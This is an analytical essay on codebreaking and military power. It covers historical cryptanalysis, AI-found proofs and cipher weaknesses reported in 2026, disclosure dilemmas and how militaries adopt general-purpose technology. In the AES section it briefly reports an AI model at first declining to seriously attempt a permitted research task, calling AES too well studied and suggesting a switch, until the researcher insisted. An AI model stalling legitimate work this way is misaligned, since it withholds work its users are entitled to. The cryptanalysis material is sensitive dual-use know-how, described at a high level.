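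IBM's designers and the National Security Agency knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974, when IBM was working on the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. IBM chose the cipher's substitution tables to resist the attack and, at the agency's request, did not explain the choice. Outsiders suspected that the unexplained tables hid a weakness. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier history in 1994.

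IBM and the NSA's lead in differential cryptanalysis lasted about 16 years. The public does not know how many foreign messages the NSA read with the method, but several ciphers from the 1980s proved weak once outsiders could try it on them. IBM's precautions in designing the Data Encryption Standard worked well. Even the improved attack that Biham and Shamir later published needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break the full standard, and no real target would encrypt that many for an enemy.

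Peter Shor, then at Bell Laboratories, published his factoring algorithm in 1994. It uses the remainders left when the powers of a starting number are divided by n, the number to be factored. These remainders eventually repeat. With n = 33, the powers of 10 leave 10, 1, 10, 1, a cycle of two steps. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 10, and the numbers on either side of it, 9 and 11, share the factors 3 and 11 respectively with 33. Some starting numbers fail, but a few tries are normally enough. For a real encryption key, the number of steps in the cycle can be hundreds of digits long. An ordinary computer could not find a cycle of that length in any practical time, but a large quantum computer could find it quickly.

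No publicly known quantum computer is large enough to break widely used public-key encryption with Shor's algorithm. So far the algorithm has mainly helped defenders, who have had three decades to develop post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. But it already gives intelligence agencies a reason to record and keep encrypted traffic in case they can decrypt it later.

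### Algorithms, hardness proofs and structural theorems

These cases suggest a rough way to sort mathematical results by military value, according to what somebody can do after learning the result.

| Kind of result | What it establishes | Use to an attacker | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast algorithm | A way to compute something with less work | Direct, if the computation protects a secret and the method is fast at the sizes in use | A warning, if the algorithm is public |
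| Hardness proof | No method of a certain kind can do the job quickly | Saves a wasted search | Confidence, if the proof covers the problem behind the cipher |
| Structural theorem | A fact about numbers, permutations or other objects | None until somebody builds a method on it | None until somebody builds a method on it |

The sorting is only a guide. Rejewski's theorem is structural and quite elementary, and it became valuable because German operators typed their keys twice.

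Most of the misunderstanding about algorithms comes from input size. Computer scientists usually compare methods by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer, ignoring constant factors, so a method can be far better by that measure and still be slower on every input anyone will ever have. "Polynomial time", the usual standard for an efficient method, means only that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. IlSoftware.it describes a hypothetical factoring method whose work grows as the tenth power of that length. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 41 million years to factor a 2,048-bit RSA key this way.

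In November 2026, Google's AI system Cogentic proved a tighter upper limit on how long factoring takes. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that the previous limit dated from 1992, and that the best practical method already appears to run at the faster rate, though nobody has proved that it always does. If one ignores the smaller terms in the two formulas, the new limit is lower than the old one only for numbers of more than ten trillion digits. Anthropic's AI found a quantum attack on lattice-based encryption that has the same limitation. At the sizes in use, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

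Some improvements apply at ordinary input sizes but are modest. Radar and sonar sets constantly compute Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes an OpenAI proof that cuts the arithmetic for N samples from about N log N steps to about N√(log N). For a million samples, the logarithm is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so even with no hidden overhead the reduction would be only a little over fourfold. That would help a radar designer, but a faster chip could provide the same gain.

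### The proofs of October and November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the prime numbers thin out very regularly, so that the count of primes below x never differs from a known formula by much more than √x.

The proof does not threaten RSA, even though RSA uses primes. To break a 2,048-bit key, an attacker has to find the two primes whose product is a particular n, out of about 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right size. Knowing how many primes there are doesn't help with that. Mathematicians had also believed the hypothesis for generations, so anyone with a codebreaking algorithm that worked only if the hypothesis was true could have run it before the proof and checked whether readable messages came out.

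Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs. Computing the determinant of an n-by-n table takes at most a fixed power of n additions and multiplications, and the proofs show that no fixed power is enough for the permanent. Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic's version proves a lower bound on the number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. Both are hardness proofs, and no widely used cipher depends on permanents.

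OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. Suppose an army wants to put checkpoints at as few junctions as possible, while making sure every road has a checkpoint at one end or the other. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum. The theorem implies that no efficient method can guarantee appreciably better results on every map, unless P = NP. Planners can still find better answers for particular maps.

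Another result from the same period comes closer to an attack. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that a standard NP problem, finding a way to satisfy a long list of simple logical conditions, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it, so a faster algorithm exists than most specialists had thought possible. A codebreaker can in principle write the search for a key as such a list. But the list for a modern cipher is very long, and an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly than exponentially may not help at that length. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

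### What a proof that P = NP would give an attacker

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Finding a cipher key is an NP problem, since anyone with a sample of encrypted traffic can test whether a guessed key turns it into sensible text. If P = NP, polynomial-time methods exist for finding the keys of almost every cipher now in use and for forging digital signatures.

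A proof that P = NP might not be worth much to an attacker on its own. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Axios that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin described a program that would solve NP search problems in polynomial time if P = NP. But it runs all possible programs side by side and checks their answers, so it would spend an astronomical amount of time on useless programs before it reached a good one.

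A practical method for solving NP problems, whose solutions can be hard to find but are easy to check, would let its owner read most encrypted traffic and solve many difficult problems in logistics, engineering and drug design. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits of P = NP while leaving encryption unbroken.

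Even a practical method would not break the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it. For every possible message of that length, some key produces the intercepted text, so the attacker cannot tell a right guess from a wrong one. The pad is inconvenient, but a government that can deliver keys by courier can use it for its most important messages.

Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, but a proof of this would not guarantee that today's ciphers are safe. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Every call* that P ≠ NP is necessary for cryptography based on hard problems but not sufficient. The proof would show only that some problems in NP have hard cases. Factoring might still have a fast algorithm that nobody has found, and a cipher's underlying problem must be hard for nearly every key, not just in the worst case.

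### Why cryptographers worry about the ability behind the proofs

Nobody has proved that RSA or any other widely used public-key system is secure. People trust these systems because capable mathematicians have attacked them for decades and failed. That was good evidence as long as future attackers were likely to resemble past ones. In a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, so the failed attacks are now weaker evidence of security. Aaronson thinks it would be astonishingly good luck if every current system survived.

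Skill at proving things impossible is also linked to skill at finding algorithms. In October, OpenAI's AI found a faster way to multiply large matrices, and in November it proved that no method can have a running time that grows more slowly with matrix size. Aaronson expects some of the coming algorithms to break systems now in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that its researchers and OpenAI's had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

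In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green was fairly optimistic about AI becoming good at finding flaws. He thought there could be no better time for it, because the world is already replacing its public-key systems in response to quantum computers. He made an exception for two possibilities: that AI undermines all the hard problems, or that we live in what the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo called Minicrypt, a world where ordinary secret-key ciphers can be secure but public-key encryption cannot. Minicrypt would hurt banks and internet companies badly, but armed forces less, because they could go back to delivering keys by courier, as they did when Cocks made his discovery.

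## The cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had worked out. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected any system in use. Four months later, the American and British governments were warning about a different discovery that affected systems in use.

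### HAWK

A digital signature lets a browser or phone check that a website or software update is genuine. NIST has been collecting signature schemes that should withstand quantum computers, and one of them, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker has to find the rotation that fits one grid exactly onto another, which gets very hard as the number of dimensions grows.

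Cryptographers had already proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but they had not shown whether this was possible for HAWK's grid. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion operations a second, the old attack would take about 585 years and the new one less than five minutes. In practice, the code Anthropic released takes a few hours.

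HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers had published as a challenge. For the two sizes meant for real use, The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated number of elementary logic steps needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Both attacks remain far from practical. The designers could have restored the original security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) reports that they withdrew the scheme.

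The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and a library of published papers. The researcher overseeing them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly kept the project organised. One copy dropped the key idea as unworkable, but a second pursued it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

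Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, found it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. Most public-key schemes have been studied in depth by only a few people, so other weaknesses of this kind may remain undiscovered. A small intelligence service with access to a comparable model could easily afford to spend $100,000 looking for them.

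### AES and the cost of checking

AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds of the same operation. Cryptanalysts often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on seven rounds, which builds a huge table of intermediate results and looks values up in it. At one stage of the older attack, the attacker had to try 256 possible values. The model found a kind of fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try them. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but the model also found other savings. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures it.

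The attack is still far too slow to be practical. The attacker would need 2⁸⁹ operations and would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion messages a second, encrypting them would take more than a million billion years. The real cipher also has three more rounds than the version attacked.

At first the model did not make a serious attempt. It responded that AES was too well studied for any easy attack to remain, and later suggested switching to another cipher. The researcher sent a few short messages insisting on a result worth publishing, and the model produced the main idea three days after the last one. It took about a week in total to find the attack. Two Anthropic researchers, neither a specialist in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

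The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run 2⁸⁹ operations, so checking the AES attack means following the argument and counting the steps on paper. Green was not sure how much of the AES speed-up would remain once every detail was worked out. He also finds that models are better at producing plausible results than correct ones. A computer-checked proof would help, but an expert would still have to check that it proves the relevant theorem.

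This bottleneck matters less to a codebreaker than to an academic, because a codebreaker can check an attack by using it on real messages and seeing whether the output makes sense. Mythos Preview also attacked 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, and recovered keys in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic was more confident in that result than in the AES one, although its researchers had studied it for less time.

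### The lattice papers of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. These are two post-quantum standards that NIST published in 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both are meant to replace RSA and other systems that Shor's algorithm could break on a large quantum computer.

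The new algorithm runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. As an invented example of how such a method can overtake an older one, suppose that an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2 to the power n/4 steps and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. At n = 4,096, the new attack is far slower, taking 2¹⁷²⁸ steps compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for the old one. At n = 16,384, the new attack is far faster, taking 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps compared with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

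The real algorithm also has an advantage only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM belongs to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers who assessed the papers. He told ITPro, in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

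ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose points follow an extra algebraic pattern. The pattern keeps keys short, but an attacker may be able to exploit it. Unstructured lattices lack the pattern and need much longer keys. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the four papers as showing how a solution to one lattice problem helps with another, and refining estimates of how well existing attacks work. Links between problems can support a cipher, because it is probably hard to break if breaking it would also solve a problem that nobody has been able to solve.

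The review group advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. It recommended the highest security level that each application can support. It also encouraged systems whose owners can replace a scheme quickly, and hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a further request that AI companies report which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt. Outsiders need to know the effort to judge whether a failed attack is reassuring.

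Experts disagree about what the lattice result means for the new standards. Anthropic still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) finds the result reassuring because it shows that the AI companies are attacking these standards and that this was the best they could find. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised that a warning about AI led to a recommendation of newer algorithms, which people have studied less and AI may therefore break more easily. Hybrids partly address this concern, because the older scheme still protects the data if the newer one fails.

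### Two American statements on one day

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems support intelligence work, military command and weapons. The agency said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It said these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

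The same day, the NSA signed a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. After consulting the companies, the three found that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

The statements are compatible, but only just. The NSA's warning was for people who must keep secrets from foreign intelligence services for decades, while the joint statement was mainly for the public. A threat can be significant but not immediate, or immediate only for a few valuable targets. Neither statement confirms Valsorda's suggestion that the attack may be barely practical, so that few organisations could afford to run it now but more could later.

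On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and concerned algorithms in current use. He also said that it was separate from the lattice papers and that the centre had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

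Neither American statement named a broken algorithm or gave the method of attack or its cost. Whitehouse declined to say which algorithms were affected or whether the attack needed a quantum computer. Officials did not say who found the weaknesses. According to a Reuters report, *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), the Financial Times attributed the discoveries to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic declined to comment, and OpenAI did not reply to Reuters.

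### What outsiders have inferred

Most of the speculation concerns P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. An elliptic curve in cryptography is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. A user adds a standard point to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result. An attacker has to recover the secret number from the result, and for a 256-bit curve the best publicly known method on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

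Valsorda inferred from the NSA's detailed advice that such elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The agency asked system owners to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, and its examples covered every elliptic curve except two larger ones. It did not single out RSA and accepted it as a temporary fallback. It also allowed a popular hybrid method that it had previously advised against, which Valsorda took as a sign that the agency was in a hurry.

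The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objects that the NSA dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, so its absence from the list is weak evidence of a new attack. That is a fair point about the list, but it doesn't explain the change of policy on hybrids. Kobeissi sees no sign of a practical break, but according to the Reuters report, he thinks the discoveries have probably weakened a family of curves that includes P-256.

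Google has announced that after 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will show a full-page warning when a site's certificate depends on a P-256 signature. A certificate is a signed file used to verify a website's identity. Just over half of those issued in November contained a P-256 key. Google endorsed the US government's guidance and may know more than it has made public. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from P-256 but says it has no inside information, so its decision adds little evidence that P-256 is weak.

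Schneier reports that one anonymous source, whom he calls reliable, told him P-256 was broken, but he says he does not know the details. Cryptographers call a scheme broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can read a message protected by it. Reports about RSA conflict. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that systems using either RSA or elliptic curves are at risk. But *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that the discovery does not affect RSA.

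The military value of a P-256 attack depends greatly on the missing details. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) considers what an attacker might need besides the public key. If the attacker needs many signatures from one device, many targets are safe. If the attacker needs one enormous table, a rich government could pay for it once and then attack each new key cheaply. If the attacker needs nothing else and the method also works on other curves, the damage would be far wider.

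There is less evidence for claims of even stronger unpublished results. On 25 November Scott Aaronson, who expected some new algorithms to break systems in use, wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were holding back major results. thezvi thinks that many early rumours came from people misreading this as a report of a particular break. A later claim was that somebody had proved P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently do everything quantum computers can, including factoring. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied it. The discovery that Whitehouse confirmed makes Aaronson's general prediction more plausible, but it isn't evidence for claims about RSA or P = BQP.

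### Harvest now, decrypt later

The NSA says that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, a practice security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". Replacing a cipher after someone finds a way to break it does not protect this traffic, which may have been recorded years earlier.

Let s be the number of years a message must stay secret, m the years an organisation needs to change its encryption, and b the years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If s + m is greater than b, some messages will become readable too soon. Suppose an embassy needs 20 years of secrecy and 10 years to change its equipment, and an attacker breaks the old cipher in year 15. A message sent under that cipher in year 9 should stay secret until year 29, but the attacker can read it 14 years early. An organisation can estimate s and m, but if a rival keeps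 its break secret, nobody else knows b.

Dustin Moody of NIST told The Korea Times (*Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI*, 2026) that past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 15 years. Some experts see a significant chance that a quantum computer powerful enough to break current public-key cryptography will exist between 2029 and 2031. A White House memo from June 2026 requires federal agencies to replace the key-exchange methods in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and the digital signatures by the end of 2031. Most of the rest must follow by 2035.

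It makes sense to change key agreement first, because somebody who breaks an old key agreement in 2035 can read conversations recorded years earlier. Breaking an old signature scheme would only let them forge signatures from then on, and only where people still accept that scheme. Web traffic is already fairly well protected against the decryption of old recordings. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that just over half of the human traffic on Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption in October 2025. By December 2026 the share was 73%. Weapons and other equipment with built-in keys can be much harder to update.

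A codebreaking lead has a benefit that few other weapons have, because it can also expose messages recorded in the past. A state that has recorded a rival's traffic for ten years could begin reading all of it as soon as it learned to break the encryption. If recovering each key took a lot of computing, the state would have to choose its targets, but it could start with the conversations it cared about most. The identity of an agent recruited in 2018 may still matter a great deal, even if a negotiating position from that year is now worthless.

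### What a discoverer can do with a break

In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use, and by December AI companies had to decide.

Publishing lets other people check the result and start repairs. Publication worked well for HAWK because nobody was using the scheme and the designers could withdraw it. For P-256, a full description would also help attackers until the world had replaced its certificates and equipment. The damage would depend on the cost of the attack. If breaking each key cost a billion dollars, criminals would gain little, but a large intelligence agency might gain a lot.

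A discoverer can instead tell defenders first, as software companies do with ordinary bugs. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, a month before it published. It showed the lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before their release, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Word of the lattice results spread before the release. Knodel's *How to Respond* (2026) recounts that *Nature* ran a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Three days later Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that is hard to turn back into the text, but anyone can hash likely titles and look for a match, and somebody had found the title this way by the next morning.

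Some critics blamed Anthropic's secrecy for needless panic. They were right that publishing the lattice attack sooner would have done little harm, but the reviewers had to do some work before they could be sure the attack was harmless in practice. A weakness in P-256 would be much harder to keep secret. More than 60 certificate authorities, the organisations that sign certificates, use the curve, and word would probably get out if all of them were briefed.

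In the spring of 2026, Google disclosed that it had found a more efficient quantum attack on ECDSA, a common signature method based on elliptic curves, but withheld the quantum circuits. It instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a claim is true without showing how. Outsiders could therefore verify Google's claims about the circuits without seeing them, as noted in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a discussion on a NIST mailing list. This kind of disclosure warns defenders to hurry without giving attackers instructions. But rivals still learn that a better attack exists, so they know the search is worth funding.

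Telling one government is the course most likely to create a military advantage, because that government could quietly protect its own systems and keep reading everyone else's communications. The NSA both secures American communications and intercepts foreign ones. Wang suspects that the agency has known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since 2015 and warned the public only because AI could now find the same thing. This is speculation, and an agency might drop a curve to get a wider safety margin. But his reasoning about incentives is sound, because a secret break is worth less to a codebreaker once others can find it easily.

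A government also has trouble protecting its own systems without giving the secret away, because contractors and allies have to know what to replace. Within a day of the NSA listing the algorithms to look for, Valsorda and others had singled out 256-bit curves, and foreign agencies can read the same list. A rival that knows which problem has a new solution can set its own AI to work on that problem.

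Staying silent about a weakness doesn't protect anyone who uses the weak system, but it keeps the method from attackers until someone else finds or steals it. A company can also stop looking for weaknesses. Chen reportedly told OpenAI's researchers in November to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions might break encryption, including factoring and lattice problems. Schneier expects this to help for a few months, until openly available models catch up. If the Financial Times is right that both OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the discoveries, silence from one of them might not have kept the methods secret, and neither could rule out that a third laboratory had found the same weaknesses.

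## How general-purpose technologies add to military power

The AI models that found weaknesses in ciphers in 2026 can also write software, translate documents and help engineers design machine parts. Because AI has so many uses, many scholars compare it with electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, rather than with nuclear weapons.

Besides continual improvement and wide use, economists identify general-purpose technologies by their dependence on complementary inventions, which are changes people have to make in other technologies before they get the full benefit. Factory owners at first used electricity just to replace the central engine that drove all their machines. They gained much more later by giving each machine its own motor, which required new machine tools and a new factory layout.

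In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe do not count aircraft engines as a general-purpose technology because they have few uses outside aircraft, even though they have kept improving and work closely with other inventions. Ding and Dafoe point out that people speak of the computerisation of an army but have no similar word for aircraft engines.

### What electricity did for armies and navies

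Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces in many small ways, after a long delay, and partly by making civilian industry more productive. Electricity is their main case. In the late nineteenth century people expected it to produce a war-winning weapon. One publication predicted electric rays of destruction in 1896, and a magazine predicted in 1911 that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and make guns obsolete.

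Navies bought searchlights, telephones, radios and electrical equipment for firing guns, but the predicted ray weapons never arrived. On the dreadnought, a new type of battleship, electrical communications and range finders let officers direct the heavy guns from one place, which made long-range fire much more effective. Radio also created a weakness that enemies could exploit. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, and in the First World War British radio intelligence tracked German submarines.

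Electricity's indirect effect on military power was at least as large as its direct effect. Electric motors helped factories mass-produce standard goods, including weapons. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Armed forces took decades to make full use of radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but its global radio network was still patchy in 1914. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

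Armed forces also had to compete with private firms for skilled people. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army had wired its coastal forts for direct current, but civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Running a separate system became so expensive that the army eventually switched too.

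Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test how much civilian industry mattered. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, subsidised firms and developed electric mines good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical company and imported vital parts, such as high-voltage transformers, until the First World War cut off supplies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans had access to Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

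A poor country might do badly with any new technology, so the comparison also covers submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few non-military uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. Its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic, compared with 15 for the British, and it launched the first submarine minelayer. This supports the argument, but not very strongly, because the numbers are small, Russian submarines depended on German engines, and bad generalship also contributed to the defeat at Tannenberg.

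If AI follows the timetable of electricity, its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s, some four decades after the breakthroughs in deep learning of the early 2010s. One historical case is weak evidence for a date, and Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that general-purpose technologies have come to raise productivity sooner over time. They expect AI's military effects to be greater in communications, intelligence and logistics than in weapons. They also think a large supply of ordinary AI engineers will help an army more than a few star researchers.

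Ding applies similar reasoning to whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the country that puts a general-purpose technology to use fastest across its economy gains the most, even if the technology was invented elsewhere. Historians often explain a great power's rise instead by its inventions in leading industries, such as textiles and steam engines in the First Industrial Revolution. A reviewer in Asia Policy (2025) calls Ding's answer "provocative albeit unsatisfying".

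By that standard, the leader in AI is not obvious. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, cites a November 2025 Microsoft estimate that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI. Because China's population is much larger, that came to about 58 million Americans and 150 million Chinese. Ding's theory gives more weight to the share than to the total, but either could be high in a country whose factories and armed forces had hardly changed how they work.

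### Money, organisation and the aircraft carrier

Armed forces may fail to exploit a technology even when their own country invented it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains such failures with his adoption-capacity theory. According to the theory, who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it takes to adopt. By "military innovation" he means a new way of fighting, which may come years after the device that makes it possible.

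Carrier aviation is expensive and requires a navy to change a great deal. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was also the best in the world at using battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and came to use the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own, an idea that admirals who had made their careers in battleships found hard to accept.

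The difference came from the navies' institutions, not their technology. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, all three had similar opportunities in aviation between the wars but were not equally able to exploit them. Even the American carrier force began the Second World War fragile and unsure of its doctrine, and learned much of what it needed in combat.

Other navies have found aircraft carriers hard to copy. Crews have to launch and recover planes from a moving ship while coordinating with the rest of the fleet, which takes years of practice. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. In 2018 Horowitz judged that China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent.

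Most countries never tried to acquire aircraft carriers. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's 2010 book on the theory, quotes his finding that they much preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at far lower cost. Nuclear weapons are different. They are very expensive, but an army does not have to reorganise much to own them, and even a crude bomb is extremely powerful. Money was therefore the main obstacle for countries that wanted them, and it has become a smaller one as information has spread and more scientists have gained nuclear experience.

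The theory also explains some early uses of AI. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video with AI, was fairly easy to adopt because it did not threaten anyone's status. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot, would have been more disruptive. The US military did not fund its production, which Horowitz blames on bureaucratic resistance.

Horowitz thought that military AI might spread quickly if commercial firms kept leading its development, which would narrow the gap between strong and weak states. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one electric generator did not electrify an army, so countries with strong civilian AI industries could increase their lead. The history of electricity supports their view, but people had to adapt electricity to each new use themselves, which may not be true of AI.

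### A technology that can do research

Engineers had to invent each application of electricity, such as radio, and part of the delay in electrifying armed forces came from waiting for those inventions. An AI system that can do research could invent some of its own applications, in many fields at once.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI systems will bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The argument is based on how fast research effort grows. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. As long as AI does only a small share of research, this hardly affects the growth of total research effort. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows at a rate set mainly by AI.

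The military consequences could be large even if only one field speeds up. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would reach a level otherwise expected in 2130. That is fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when America's new Columbia-class missile submarines are due to retire, and the field would reach it before the last of the twelve had first deployed. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on submarines as a nuclear deterrent because they are hard to find.

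Better magnetic sensors might make submarines easier to find, because a submarine's metal hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors can pick up very faint distortions, but they need extreme cooling. AI may help researchers find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so even without background noise, a sensor a thousand times as sensitive would detect the same submarine only ten times as far away. Watching an ocean would still take a great many sensors, and finding and destroying every submarine at once would be even harder.

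Pruet and colleagues list undersea sensing among four fields in which a breakthrough could upset deterrence:

- **Materials and stealth:** coatings that absorb radar and infrared could hide aircraft and ships, so that governments get less warning of an attack.
- **Undersea sensing:** new kinds of sensor could make missile submarines detectable.
- **Cryptanalysis:** a break in encryption could expose military communications or let an enemy send false messages in a crisis.
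- **Energy storage:** better batteries would let cheap unmanned craft operate for longer, which would help defenders but could also threaten nuclear forces.

These are only examples. Several important advances, including the quantum algorithms for codebreaking and the gene-editing method CRISPR, came as a surprise.

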